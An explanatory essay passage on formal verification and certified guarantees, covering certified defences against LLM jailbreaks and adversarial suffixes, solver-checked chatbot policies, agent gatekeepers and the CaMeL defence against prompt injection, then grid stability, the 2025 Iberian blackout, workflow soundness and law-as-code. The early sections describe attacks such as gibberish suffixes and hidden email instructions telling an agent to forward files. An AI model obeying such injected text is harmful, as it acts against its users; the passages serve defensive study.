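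*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls this number the *certified radius*. Keeping only 3 words would raise the radius to 2 if the classifier still answered "harmful" 90% of the time, but the classifier will probably do worse with fewer words. If the program keeps every word, each sample contains the attacker's change, so the method certifies nothing. *AdaptDel* (2025) adjusts the share of words that the program deletes.

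*CluCERT* (2025) gives an example in which replacing one word with a synonym reverses a language model's judgement of a text's sentiment. It filters the input and computes the certified radius on what remains, to reduce computation and strengthen the bounds. The guarantee therefore depends on the filter keeping the important words.

Voting is harder with a chatbot because it produces free text rather than class labels. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds an oracle that sorts each output into a class, such as harmful or harmless. The certificate shows that the class stays the same, but whether the class is right depends on the oracle. Standard smoothing also needs tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input. At one second per answer, 100,000 samples take about 28 hours for a single prompt. The paper studies how few samples can be used before the certificate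 becomes too weak.

Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past a safety filter by adding a string of apparent gibberish to the end. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar and colleagues run the filter on the full prompt and on 20 shortened versions, with between 1 and 20 tokens erased from the end. If the filter detects the plain request, this method also catches that request with any ending of up to 20 tokens, because one of the versions checked is the plain request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 21 runs of the filter cover about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token endings. But an attacker can still reword the request itself, and the filter may not detect the new wording.

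### Translating a written policy into logic

Many companies need a chatbot only to apply a written policy correctly. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. Harm is easy to define here, because a wrong answer is one that contradicts the policy.

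*Position* (2026), which argues that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, helps explain when a formal version is worth writing. An ordinary-language description needs at least σ + Δ bits, where σ is the amount of detail the task requires and Δ is the *translation gap*, the overhead of using a general-purpose language. A formal description has no such gap, but it has to specify every detail, including those the task doesn't require. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the formal version takes 1,500 bits and the translation gap is 800. If the task requires 1,000 bits of detail, ordinary language needs at least 1,800, so the formal version is shorter. If the task requires only 100, ordinary language may need only 900. Refund policies resemble the first case, since nearly every detail matters to some customer. But if the company's policy already exists in English, somebody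 still has to translate it into the formal language.

Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. A language model reads the policy and drafts variables and logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver checks the translation against the rules.

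Suppose a shop's policy reads: "Customers can get a refund within 30 days if the item is unopened. Sale items are refundable only if faulty." A draft might be:

*refund* if and only if (d ≤ 30) and *unopened* and (not *sale* or *faulty*),

where d is the number of days since the customer placed the order.

A customer bought a kettle in the sale 10 days ago. She hasn't opened the box and reports no fault. The chatbot tells her she can have a refund. In the formula, d is 10 and the box is unopened, but the last bracket is false, because the kettle was a sale item and isn't faulty. The rule therefore gives no refund, so the solver rejects the chatbot's answer.

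Another customer ordered a lamp at full price on 1 March, received it on 10 March and asks for a refund on 5 April. The chatbot refuses because more than 30 days have passed since the order. Since d is 35, the solver proves that the refusal follows from the rules. But the policy doesn't state when the 30 days begin. If the shop meant the date of delivery, only 26 days have passed and the customer is entitled to the money, so the refusal is wrong even though the proof is correct.

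Amazon's researchers describe a safeguard that translates a statement several times and compares the results. It catches translations that disagree, but here every translation would use the same definition of d. The shop could instead ask its manager about a case where the readings differ, such as an item ordered 35 days ago and delivered 26 days ago. A careful reviewer who reads the formula might also notice that it refuses refunds on faulty sale items once the customer has opened the box, even though people usually discover a fault only after opening it.

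Ambiguities multiply. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, studies rules with n ambiguous terms that have two meanings each, which gives 2ⁿ readings. Young proves that deciding whether any reading satisfies a given set of constraints is *NP-complete*, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The paper's example is a chatbot that has to be helpful, honest and protective of privacy:

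- "Helpful" means giving users what they request or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means not sharing data or not recording conversations.

In the example, a chatbot that gives users what they request must record conversations, and one that corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests. Five of the eight readings satisfy both constraints.

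NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as n grows, so Young goes too far in inferring that a system which responds quickly to complex questions of this kind cannot be verifying its interpretation completely. Twenty terms give about a million readings, which a computer can check in well under a second. The more serious problem is that five consistent readings remain, and the solver cannot determine which one the policy's writers meant.

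Amazon's own advertised figure for the accuracy of its checks is "up to 99%", but even a 1% error rate can matter. If a chatbot gives a million answers, 5% of them are wrong and the checker approves 1% of the wrong ones, customers receive 500 wrong answers certified as correct. The checker also examines only the parts of an answer that it can express in the policy's variables, so it may approve a correct statement about refunds and miss bad advice about wiring the lamp in the same answer.

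Independent researchers have tested the same basic method on logic puzzles. In *LINC* (2023), Olausson, Gu and colleagues had language models translate puzzles into formal logic and a theorem prover do the reasoning. GPT-4 scored 26 percentage points higher this way than when it reasoned in words on puzzles in simple artificial English, but did about equally well either way on puzzles in more natural English. Some translations failed because they omitted facts that human readers take for granted. Current models probably translate much better than GPT-4 did, but even a perfect translator couldn't determine when a policy's 30-day period begins if the policy doesn't say.

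### Restricting what the system can say

A company can also limit the answers a chatbot can give. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot can only choose from 200 answers that its pharmacists have written. Software can enforce this for every possible input, so no user can make the chatbot produce a new sentence. But an approved answer can still be wrong for the question. If the pharmacists divide questions into 50 kinds, they can review all 10,000 combinations of kind of question and answer. The system still has to sort each customer's message into the right kind, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

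The shop could use the language model only to fill in a form that records the order number, whether the box is open and whether the item is faulty. The customer confirms the entries, and an ordinary program looks up the dates and applies the rule. Engineers can verify that program by the usual methods. The customer may still lie or misunderstand the form, and the shop still has to decide when the 30 days begin, but the language model no longer decides who gets a refund. Adding a free-text box to explain the decision would remove part of this protection.

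### Checking actions instead of words

Language models increasingly act as *agents*, using other software to send messages, change records or make payments. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, concedes in a comment on Ammann's post that proofs about the internal workings of today's large language models are unlikely to be practical. He wants to put a *gatekeeper* between the model and the world. It would let a solution through only after checking a proof that the solution meets the specification.

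For a refund agent, a few rules may be enough. Suppose the gatekeeper allows a payment only if it goes to the card that paid for the order, doesn't exceed what remains of the price after earlier refunds, and keeps the day's total refunds within £2,000. Let T be the day's total so far and r the proposed refund, both in pounds. T starts each day at zero, and the gatekeeper pays only if T + r ≤ 2,000, so T never exceeds 2,000. This limit is another inductive invariant, and it holds whichever of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages a customer sends.

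The proof holds only if the agent has no other way to pay and the gatekeeper handles one payment at a time. If it handled two at once, each could pass the check and together they could exceed the daily limit. The agent could still refund £2,000 a day to customers who aren't entitled to it, but the limit caps the loss at an amount the shop can afford while it investigates.

Agents also read text that strangers wrote, and an attacker can hide instructions in it, such as a line in an email telling the agent to forward the user's files. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a defence called CaMeL. One language model writes a short program from the user's request alone. Another reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a policy. If the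 user asks the agent to send a document to a colleague, text in an email can't add a step to the program, and the policy can block an address that came from an untrusted source.

With this protection, the agent completed 77% of the tasks in an office benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data goes. If an email contains a false claim, the agent may still repeat it in a summary, and the user may believe it.

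Young would go further and limit what a machine can physically do. A robot's hardware can cap its speed, force and reach whatever its software commands, just as a circuit breaker trips when the current is too high. This works well against a robot arm that moves too fast, but not against a robot that stays within those limits and hands over the wrong medicine.

When an action consists mostly of words, such as sending an email, a gatekeeper can check who receives it, how many emails the agent sends and whether a secret file is attached. It can't establish that the message won't persuade the recipient to do something dangerous, because that would require a model of the recipient, which nobody has.

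## Extending the method to power grids and other infrastructure

A power grid is easier to model than the reader of an email, because its machines obey known equations. It is still difficult to model because it has so many machines, engineers know little about some of them, and a fault in one can reach the others within seconds.

### One generator and one fault

A power station's generator has a heavy rotor that turns in step with the grid. Steam or water pushes the rotor round, and the electrical load holds it back. Let δ be the angle by which the rotor runs ahead of the grid. The generator then delivers the power P_max·sin δ, where P_max is the most that the connection can transfer. If this differs from the mechanical power P_m, the rotor speeds up or slows down:

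(2H/ω₀) · d²δ/dt² = P_m − P_max·sin δ.

The inertia constant H is the number of seconds the rotor's stored energy could supply the generator's full output. On a 50 Hz grid, ω₀ is 2π·50, or about 314 radians per second.

Suppose H is 5 seconds and, in units of the generator's rated power, P_m is 1 and P_max is 2. In normal running sin δ is ½, so the rotor is 30° ahead. A short circuit then stops all power transfer, and the rotor accelerates until the protection clears the fault. After that, while δ is between 30° and 150°, the connection takes more power than the turbine supplies, which slows the rotor. If the rotor passes 150°, it accelerates again and falls out of step with the grid.

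Engineers can tell which will happen without computing the whole motion. The *equal-area test* compares the energy the rotor gains during the fault with the most the connection can take back before 150°. On a graph of power against angle, both are areas. If the protection clears the fault at the angle δ_c, the areas are equal when

δ_c − π/6 = ∫ (2·sin δ − 1) dδ, taken from δ_c to 5π/6.

This gives cos δ_c = π/3 − √3/2 ≈ 0.181, so δ_c is about 79.6°. During the fault the rotor accelerates at a constant rate and reaches that angle after

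t = √(4H·(δ_c − π/6)/ω₀) = √(20 · 0.865/314) ≈ 0.235 seconds.

The generator stays in step if the protection clears the fault within this *critical clearing time*. Halving the inertia constant H reduces the limit to about 0.166 seconds, because the limit varies with the square root of H. High-voltage circuit breakers usually clear a fault in about 0.1 seconds, so both generators would stay in step, though the one with less inertia would have a smaller margin.

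The energy in this test serves as a Lyapunov function, a type of certificate that lets a verifier avoid following every path. The example also shows why it is dangerous to compare only the states before and after an event. The rotor is at 30° in both steady states, yet a 0.3-second fault makes the generator lose synchronism.

### The loss of any one part

Grid operators plan by the *N − 1 rule*, which requires a grid with N elements to keep working after losing any one of them. Suppose the fault in the example also takes out a line and lowers the maximum transfer from 2 to 1.5. The critical clearing time then falls from 0.235 to about 0.18 seconds, even though the generator's new steady angle of about 42° looks harmless.

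A grid with 5,000 elements needs 5,000 such checks. If each takes a second, one computer finishes in under an hour and a half. Checking every pair would take 145 days, and checking every group of three would take about 660 years. The rule therefore makes sensible use of computing time, but it assumes that one loss does not cause another.

### The Iberian blackout

That assumption failed on 28 April 2025, when all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Generators disconnected one after another because the voltage was too high. On its page *28 April 2025 Blackout*, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the event as the first of its kind.

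*Reactive power* flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment. It delivers no energy on average, but equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A long power line does both, but the amount it absorbs is proportional to the square of its current. If the current falls by 20%, the absorption falls by 36% and the voltage rises.

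These are the main events, from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a press briefing on the investigation, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators cut exports and reconnect lines, which also raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to climb, and large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
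| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Most of the renewable plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, meaning they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, since updated with findings from the final report, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that at a typical setting, losing 500 MW of output removed about 100 megavars (MVAr) of absorption. The Granada plants were absorbing 165 MVAr when they disconnected.

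Each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the voltage at neighbouring plants rises by 2 kV for every 100 MVAr of absorption lost. Losing the 165 MVAr then adds 3.3 kV. A plant whose protection allows a rise of 3 kV disconnects, while one that allows 5 kV stays connected. But if the first plant had been absorbing 100 MVAr, its loss adds another 2 kV, which brings the total rise to 5.3 kV, and the second plant disconnects too.

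The ordinary reserves were of little use against this. In slides from June 2025, EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, judged that the grid had enough reserve to replace a sudden loss of 2 gigawatts, the output of two nuclear reactors. The three large disconnections totalled 2.01 gigawatts. The reserves could have replaced most of the missing power, but the loss of absorption destabilised the grid.

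### What the planners' models assumed

Spain's planners relied on simulation rather than proof, but a proof built on the same assumptions would also have failed. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), states that its daily calculations always assumed that all generators met their legal obligations. The operator has an interest in this account, which shifts attention to the generators, but the final report partly supports it.

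| Part of the system | What planners or rules relied on | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional power stations | They absorb reactive power according to a formula | Several matched the formula less than 75% of the time, and the rules set no required speed of response |
| Renewable plants | They keep a fixed power factor | They did, so their absorption fell with their output |
| Overvoltage protection | Plants stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV | Some plants had lower settings, and some disconnected with no delay |
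| Shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power | Operators connect them by hand | About 58% of the capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to add the rest |
| Rooftop solar panels | Nobody monitored most of them | Many disconnected as the voltage rose |

A grid model that assumes lawful behaviour has the same weakness as a self-driving car's model that assumes pedestrians use crossings. But the second row describes a worse problem, because the renewable plants made the voltage less stable by following the rules. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) notes that Red Eléctrica had already identified this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules.

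The Granada transformer shows how a model can track the wrong variable. According to Albustami and Taha, the 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV just before the transformer disconnected, within the usual European limit of 420 kV. The protection measured the voltage on the plant's side of the transformer. If the transformer had been set, for example, to give 220 kV when the grid was at 380 kV, the plant's side would have been at about 242 kV when the grid reached 417.9 kV. That is 10% above the plant side's rating, although the grid was only 4.5% above its own. Standard computer checks of what happens after each possible equipment loss look at the transmission voltages, and only after the system has settled.

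Even a good model of the grid that morning might soon have been out of date. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected the voltage, whereas operators' tools typically rerun their analysis every 5 or 10 minutes. Two Spanish generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for this review, which is more critical of the grid operator than ENTSO-E is. ENTSO-E considers that the operators' measures successfully damped the power swings, while EPRI argues that they treated the symptoms, because the swings kept returning. Both agree that voltages rose after these measures.

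### What the models reproduced afterwards

After the event, the expert panel simulated what might have prevented it. Power Magazine reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade in these simulations. More inertia would not have kept Spain in step with Europe, because plants kept disconnecting and each loss weakened the forces that held the others in step. In the generator example, inertia gained valuable milliseconds, but there the disturbance ended after a fraction of a second.

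Some of the sequence remains unexplained. About 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced their output or disconnected in the last minute for unknown reasons. Local networks' demand on the main grid also rose by about 317 MW, which the expert panel investigating the blackout attributes only partly to rooftop solar. ENTSO-E's *28 April Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) reports that the panel's 45 members gathered records from generators, large users and network companies for the factual report, published in October 2025. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* adds that some Spanish data were still missing when that report came out. The final report recommends saving a common model of the European grid immediately after any major event. Since the panel could not fully establish what was connected to the grid even with months to work, it would be unwise to trust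 a claim that a real-time model contains everything.

Albustami and Taha have built a check that addresses some of these gaps. For each possible event, it computes the voltage at each plant's own protection over the next few seconds and compares the rise with the remaining margin. Where the settings are uncertain, it uses a range, and if the range does not guarantee a positive margin, it reports insufficient data instead of classifying the plant as safe. They tested it on four standard test grids and on a model with 2,000 connection points that reproduces the mechanism of the blackout. It flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the period studied, and no plant it classified as safe then disconnected.

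This is encouraging, but the result comes from a 2,000-point model rather than the Spanish grid. The check also approximates the grid's response with linear equations. Its bounds are rigorous for those equations, but the evidence that they hold for the full nonlinear model comes from simulations. The check may be most useful when it does not certify the grid, because it then gives operators a list of plants whose settings still need to be determined.

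### Neural networks that run a grid

Grid operators regularly have to solve the *optimal power flow* problem, choosing each generator's output to meet demand cheaply without overloading a line or breaking a voltage limit. A trained neural network can approximate the answer very quickly, but a verifier then has to bound how badly the network's answers could break those limits.

The design of the network affects what a verifier can prove. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) compares two designs. In the first, the network chooses only the generators' settings, and a conventional program calculates the rest of the grid's state. The network can be small, and if the program finds a solution, supply and demand balance exactly. But a proof about the network alone covers only the settings, not the resulting line currents. In the second design, the network predicts the whole state, so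 its trainers can penalise broken limits directly. A verifier can then check every predicted voltage, but it must also bound the difference between the predicted state and the one the physics would produce.

In 2020, Andreas Venzke and colleagues computed provable worst cases for such neural networks on test grids with up to 300 connection points, using a simplified linear model of power flow. The proven bounds on the worst errors were up to ten times as large as the worst errors found by sampling. The worst cases lay at the edges of the input range, which random sampling rarely reaches. If a grid has 20 loads and the worst case requires every load to be in the top tenth of its range, a random sample meets that condition with probability 10⁻²⁰.

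That result is a reason for caution about larger systems, where researchers often return to sampling. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) trains a neural network to act as a stability certificate for grids with different layouts. Because formal verification takes significantly more computation as the system grows, the method tests the certificate on samples and adds any counterexamples to the training data. This finds many mistakes but does not prove that the certificate is correct. In ARIA's current thesis, Ammann concedes that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable, which is one reason she favours certificates. A buyer should ask what property was proved about the controller, for how large a grid, and how long the proof took, since operators change the grid's layout many times a day.

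### Advice to an operator and automatic control

ARIA's thesis allows for two uses of verified results in infrastructure. In certified advice, a planning tool recommends an action and provides a guarantee that a person can check. In closed-loop control, a controller acts by itself, with a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and the guarantee covers all three together.

Advice leaves room for human judgement about things the model omits, but its guarantee holds only if the operator acts in time and the grid has not changed since the calculation. In the Amazon cloud outage, one program acted on a check that was out of date, and a control room that makes 100 changes in a morning runs the same risk. In Spain, advice could have helped at 12:22, when the operators had minutes to decide which lines to reconnect, but it would have been useless in the last 38 seconds. The final report, as Albustami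 and Taha cite it, concludes that manual control was too slow by then and that only fast automatic devices could have limited the voltage.

Closed-loop control is quick enough for a grid, but a grid has no safe state to fall back on, as a train does when it stops. Its usual last resort is to disconnect some customers automatically, which helps when power is short because it reduces demand. Power Magazine reports that these schemes worked as designed on 28 April but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which can push the voltage up further, so a backup controller designed for power shortages may have been harmful in this emergency. A guarantee for the combined system therefore has to cover the backup's own effects in every situation that can trigger it.

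### Stock levels and telephone calls

Supply chains are slower than grids, and proving that stock will meet demand can be very simple. Suppose a hospital uses at most 40 doses of a medicine a day, and its supplier always delivers within 5 days. The hospital orders 300 doses whenever its stock falls to 200. Before the delivery arrives, it can use at most 40 · 5 = 200 doses, so it never has to turn a patient away. The delivery then lifts the stock back above 200, and the same argument applies to the next order. The proof works like the one for the water tank, except that the danger is a level that is too low instead of too high.

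The assumed values for demand (40) and delivery time (5) are the weak part. If both double, the hospital needs 800 doses to cover the wait instead of 200. An epidemic can easily double both, because it brings in more patients and makes delivery drivers ill at the same time.

Companies more often promise a *service level*, such as a 99% chance of not running out before the next delivery. Suppose demand averages 30 doses a day with a standard deviation of 6. If the days are independent, the standard deviation over 5 days is 6·√5, or about 13.4, and the hospital needs

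30 · 5 + 2.33 · 13.4 ≈ 181 doses.

If a busy day instead means that the whole week is busy, the standard deviation is 6 · 5 = 30, and the same 181 doses give a service level of only about 85%. The same mathematics applies when a million households switch on their kettles together. A manager can look for this pattern in past records by comparing weekly totals with daily ones.

Published results from ARIA's programme do not yet show how far formal methods can improve on such calculations. HASH (2026), a software company in the programme, describes projects on supply chains and manufacturing for chemicals and biological medicines, which follow earlier work with the University of Oxford. It says it is developing and testing systems with firms, but gives no results or proven guarantee. ARIA's programme page lists telecommunications among the applications ARIA sought in its second funding call,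 but gives no results for it.

Telephone engineers have made quantitative promises for more than a century. In 1917, the Danish mathematician Agner Erlang published a formula for the share of calls that a busy exchange refuses. If a mobile phone mast can carry 30 calls and demand would average 20 calls at once if none were refused, the mast refuses about 0.8% of them. If demand doubles, it refuses about 30%. The formula assumes that people decide to call independently of each other and do not redial. Both assumptions fail in a blackout, when the mast may also be running on a battery.

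### Proof by parts

No verifier could examine a whole national grid in the detail that Granada required. The natural alternative is to prove properties of each part separately and combine the results. Since each part depends on its neighbours, each proof has to show that the part will behave as specified if its neighbours do. Computer scientists call this *assume-guarantee reasoning*.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general mathematical account of the rules. For each part, someone must prove that if its state is safe and its inputs meet its assumption, its next state is also safe, and that whenever its state is safe, its outputs meet its guarantee. The parts can be combined if all their guarantees, together with the conditions assumed of the outside world, imply every part's assumption. The combined system is then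 safe if every part starts in a safe state.

Take two neighbouring regions of a grid, and let x and y be how far their voltages are from target, in kilovolts. Suppose that, a second later, half of a region's own deviation remains, 0.3 of its neighbour's has spilled over, and outside disturbances have added up to 2 kV:

new x = 0.5·x + 0.3·y + disturbance.

The same holds for y. For each region, we need to prove that it stays within 10 kV if the other does. Under that assumption, its new deviation is at most 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 kV, so both proofs succeed and neither region ever exceeds its limit.

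The argument is sound even though each region relies on the other, because the proof for each region uses its neighbour's position now to establish something about that region's position a second later. This makes the argument another induction over time. Without the delay, it could fail. For example, if two power stations are each guaranteed to stay connected as long as the other does, both guarantees hold even when both stations are disconnected.

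The method works only if the regions affect each other weakly. For a general limit b, the proof needs 0.5·b + 0.3·b + 2 ≤ b, which holds when b is at least 10 kV. If the spillover rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the smallest possible limit doubles to 20 kV. At 0.5, no limit works. No limit works either if the spillover stays at 0.3 but a region loses some of its voltage control, so that 0.7 of its own deviation remains instead of 0.5. Disconnecting plants that absorb reactive power reduces voltage control in roughly this way.

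Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) use a computer to search for suitable limits in networks of weakly coupled linear systems (*Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*). They note that finding good assumptions and guarantees is much harder than using ones somebody supplies, especially when every part depends on every other. Capucci and Myers extend the theory to nonlinear systems and prove that a result about a simplified model carries over to any detailed system the model faithfully summarises. Their ARIA-funded work is purely theoretical so far, and they leave practical tools to later research.

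The rule for combining parts would have been useful in Spain even without such tools. According to Power Magazine, Spanish rules let the grid reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The grid's guarantee therefore met the generators' assumption with at most 5 kV to spare. The renewable plants did not satisfy the rule, because the grid needed them to keep absorbing reactive power when the voltage was high and they guaranteed only a fixed ratio of reactive to active power. Anyone comparing the documents for the grid and the plants could have found that gap, but finding the plants with the wrong protection settings would have required inspection.

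### Failures that spread between infrastructures

Different companies run the electricity, gas and telephone networks, and each tends to assume that the others will keep working. In normal times this is nearly always true, so it goes unexamined. During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, power cuts meant to protect the electricity grid also shut off electricity to gas facilities that supplied the power stations. The grid and the gas network depended on each other, and the emergency measure strengthened that coupling when both were weak.

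The Iberian blackout disrupted trains, traffic lights and telephones, and the loss of telephones delayed the return of electricity. Voice links failed at local network companies and power stations whose staff had to coordinate the restart. The expert panel recommends that these companies and stations have at least 24 hours of communication that does not depend on public telephone networks. A proof by parts for the restart could then drop the assumption that those networks work, instead of having to guarantee it.

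Shared suppliers cause a similar problem. Ten hospitals may each prove that they will not run out of a medicine, assuming that the same factory can send 300 doses within 5 days. If all ten order in the same week, the factory has to supply 3,000 doses. Each hospital's proof is correct, but their assumptions cannot all hold at once, and no hospital can see this from its own records. Only the factory, or a regulator with access to all the contracts, can add up the promised doses.

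When engineers cannot bound how strongly two systems affect each other in a crisis, they can build a way to separate them. ENTSO-E's briefing records no disconnections in Portugal until 12:33:18, yet Portugal collapsed with Spain seconds later. France's protection, however, cut the alternating-current lines once Spain had fallen out of step. A small area near the border lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe had no noticeable disruption.

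## Extending the method to organisational processes

A hospital can prove that it will never run out of a medicine and still give the medicine to the wrong patient. Hospitals try to prevent such errors with procedures. A claim that a procedure is safe may refer to the written text, the software that enforces it, or what the staff do.

Suppose a hospital's policy requires nurses to scan the barcode on a patient's wristband before giving a medicine. The software refuses to record the dose without a scan, unless the nurse overrides it. On a busy night, a nurse scans a copy of the barcode that somebody has taped to the door. A verifier can check the program, and it can check the policy once people have translated it into a formal model, but neither proof shows that the nurse scanned the wristband itself.

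Ammann considers research processes a good fit for the method, and ARIA's current thesis also lists healthcare delivery and triage among its possible applications. In each case, it matters which of the three a proof would be about.

### Whether a workflow can always finish

Researchers often model a written procedure as a *workflow net*, a network of tasks with one start and one end. Tokens mark the progress of a case, which is one run through the procedure. A task can run when each of its inputs has a token, and running it removes one token from each input and adds one to each output. The workflow is *sound* if a case can still reach the end from every state it can get into, and if no other tokens are left when it does. The usual definition also requires that every task can run in at least one case.

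Suppose a hospital sends small invoices to the ward manager and large ones to the finance director, but its workflow diagram makes the payment step wait for both signatures. A £400 invoice goes to the manager, who signs it. The payment step has one of the two tokens it needs, but the other will never arrive because nobody sent the invoice to the director. No task can run, so the workflow is in *deadlock*.

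Suppose every invoice goes to both the manager and the director, and the payment step accepts either signature. The manager signs and the hospital pays, but a token remains at the director's step. When the director signs, the hospital pays again. Soundness therefore requires that no tokens are left over when the process ends.

Such mistakes occur in professional work. Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues (2007), in *Detection and Prediction of Errors in EPCs of the SAP Reference Model*, checked 604 process diagrams that the German software company SAP had published as blueprints for its customers. At least 34 (5.6%) contained errors. In one, a customer's request for a quality certificate starts two branches, which merge at a point designed for only one. The same kind of error makes the hospital pay an invoice twice.

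The true number is probably higher, because Mendling and colleagues used a weaker test called *relaxed soundness*, which requires only that every task belongs to at least one run that finishes properly. For example, a ward and the finance office might decide separately whether to rent or buy a scanner, with the order going out only if their answers match. Every task belongs to some successful run, so the workflow passes, but it gets stuck whenever the two disagree. The researchers chose the weaker test because people often draw these diagrams to show what normally happens and leave out the exceptions.

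They also tried to use features such as the number of places where branches join to predict which diagrams contained errors. Their fullest statistical model classified 95.2% of the diagrams correctly, but guessing that every diagram was error-free would have scored 94.4%. The model identified only 8 of the 34 faulty diagrams, so it cannot replace checking them all.

Repairing a faulty diagram takes knowledge of the business. Designers can make the certificate process sound by starting only one branch or by making the merge wait for both, but the checker cannot determine which they intended. Mendling and colleagues also note that their tool cannot check whether a diagram describes the real process correctly.

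### Blood transfusions and chemotherapy

A medical procedure needs a more detailed model, because much of the danger comes from exceptions and from people working at the same time. From the 2000s, the computer scientists Leon Osterweil, Lori Clarke and George Avrunin worked with nurses and doctors in Massachusetts to build such models. In *Analyzing Medical Processes* (2008), Chen, Avrunin and colleagues started from a 40-item checklist for blood transfusion in a standard nursing reference. They modelled the nurse's steps, combined them with a simpler model of the hospital's blood bank, and wrote down more than 60 properties that a safe transfusion should satisfy.

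One property was that once the nurse has asked the blood bank to prepare blood, the nurse will eventually collect it. The model checker found a case where this fails:

1. The nurse orders the blood and keeps asking the blood bank whether it is ready.
2. The blood bank looks for the patient's *type and screen*, a test of blood group and antibodies, and finds none on file.
3. The blood bank reports that the type is unknown and waits for a blood specimen.
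4. The nurse's checklist has no step for taking one, so the nurse goes on asking.

The checklist's writers had assumed that somebody would have done the test before the doctor ordered the transfusion, which is usually true. In practice, the nurse would probably ask what was causing the delay and send a specimen. The flaw is still worth fixing, since a bleeding patient may not be able to wait. Chen and colleagues report that the defects they found led to improvements in the process.

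Their translation into the checker's language is a sound over-approximation of the process model, and they report that false alarms are rare.

*Experience Modeling and Analyzing Medical Processes* (Avrunin, Clarke and colleagues, 2010) describes the same approach for chemotherapy. One rule was that a patient's consultation note must be in the record before treatment starts. The team wrote this rule as a small state machine with a starting state, a "note filed" state and a "violation" state. The machine moves to "note filed" if the note arrives first, after which treatment may follow, and to "violation" if treatment comes first. The checker then looks for a run of the process that ends in "violation".

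Even this rule left questions open, such as whether a patient who never receives chemotherapy needs a note. The team decided that they don't. The process model also allows an oncologist to dictate the note while others are preparing the treatment, because the note mainly serves billing and legal purposes. Unless some later step enforces the order, the checker will find a run in which the patient receives the drugs before the oncologist dictates the note. The clinic then has to decide whether to change the procedure or the rule.

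Building these models takes a lot of work, including regular meetings between computer scientists and clinical staff. Avrunin and colleagues try to get more out of that work by using each model for several purposes, including simulation and analysing how individual failures could lead to harm. The effort is easier to justify for blood transfusion, which thousands of hospitals perform in similar ways, than for a procedure that one clinic uses and will rewrite next year.

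### Law as code

Some laws are close to being programs. A benefits statute, for example, specifies how to calculate a payment from facts about a household. Legislators typically state a general rule and then add exceptions, sometimes many pages later, which makes the text hard to translate into ordinary code.

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed a programming language for this purpose and described it in *Catala* (2021). Lawyers and programmers work through the statute together and write the code for each article directly beneath it. The language has built-in support for general rules and exceptions, so the code can follow the structure of the law.

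A hypothetical law grants families a benefit of €100 a month for each child. One article cuts it to €50 for families with high incomes, and another, much later in the law, sets it at €90 for families in overseas territories. The law doesn't specify which amount applies to high-income families overseas. An ordinary program would give them whichever amount the programmer happened to test for first, perhaps without anyone noticing. Catala reports a conflict because two exceptions apply and neither has priority. A solver can also search for such households before any of them submits a claim, just as it searches for a case in which a tank overflows.

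The three researchers used Catala to encode the rules for French family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation. They also proved that the central steps of their compiler are correct. This proof helps show that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies, but lawyers still have to read that code and judge whether it matches the law.

Raphaël Monat, Aymeric Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) later showed that small gaps in a text's rules on dates can affect outcomes. A right that begins one month after 31 January, for example, could begin on 28 February or 1 March. Their analysis looks for calculations where this choice could change the result, and it found several in the rules for French housing benefits.

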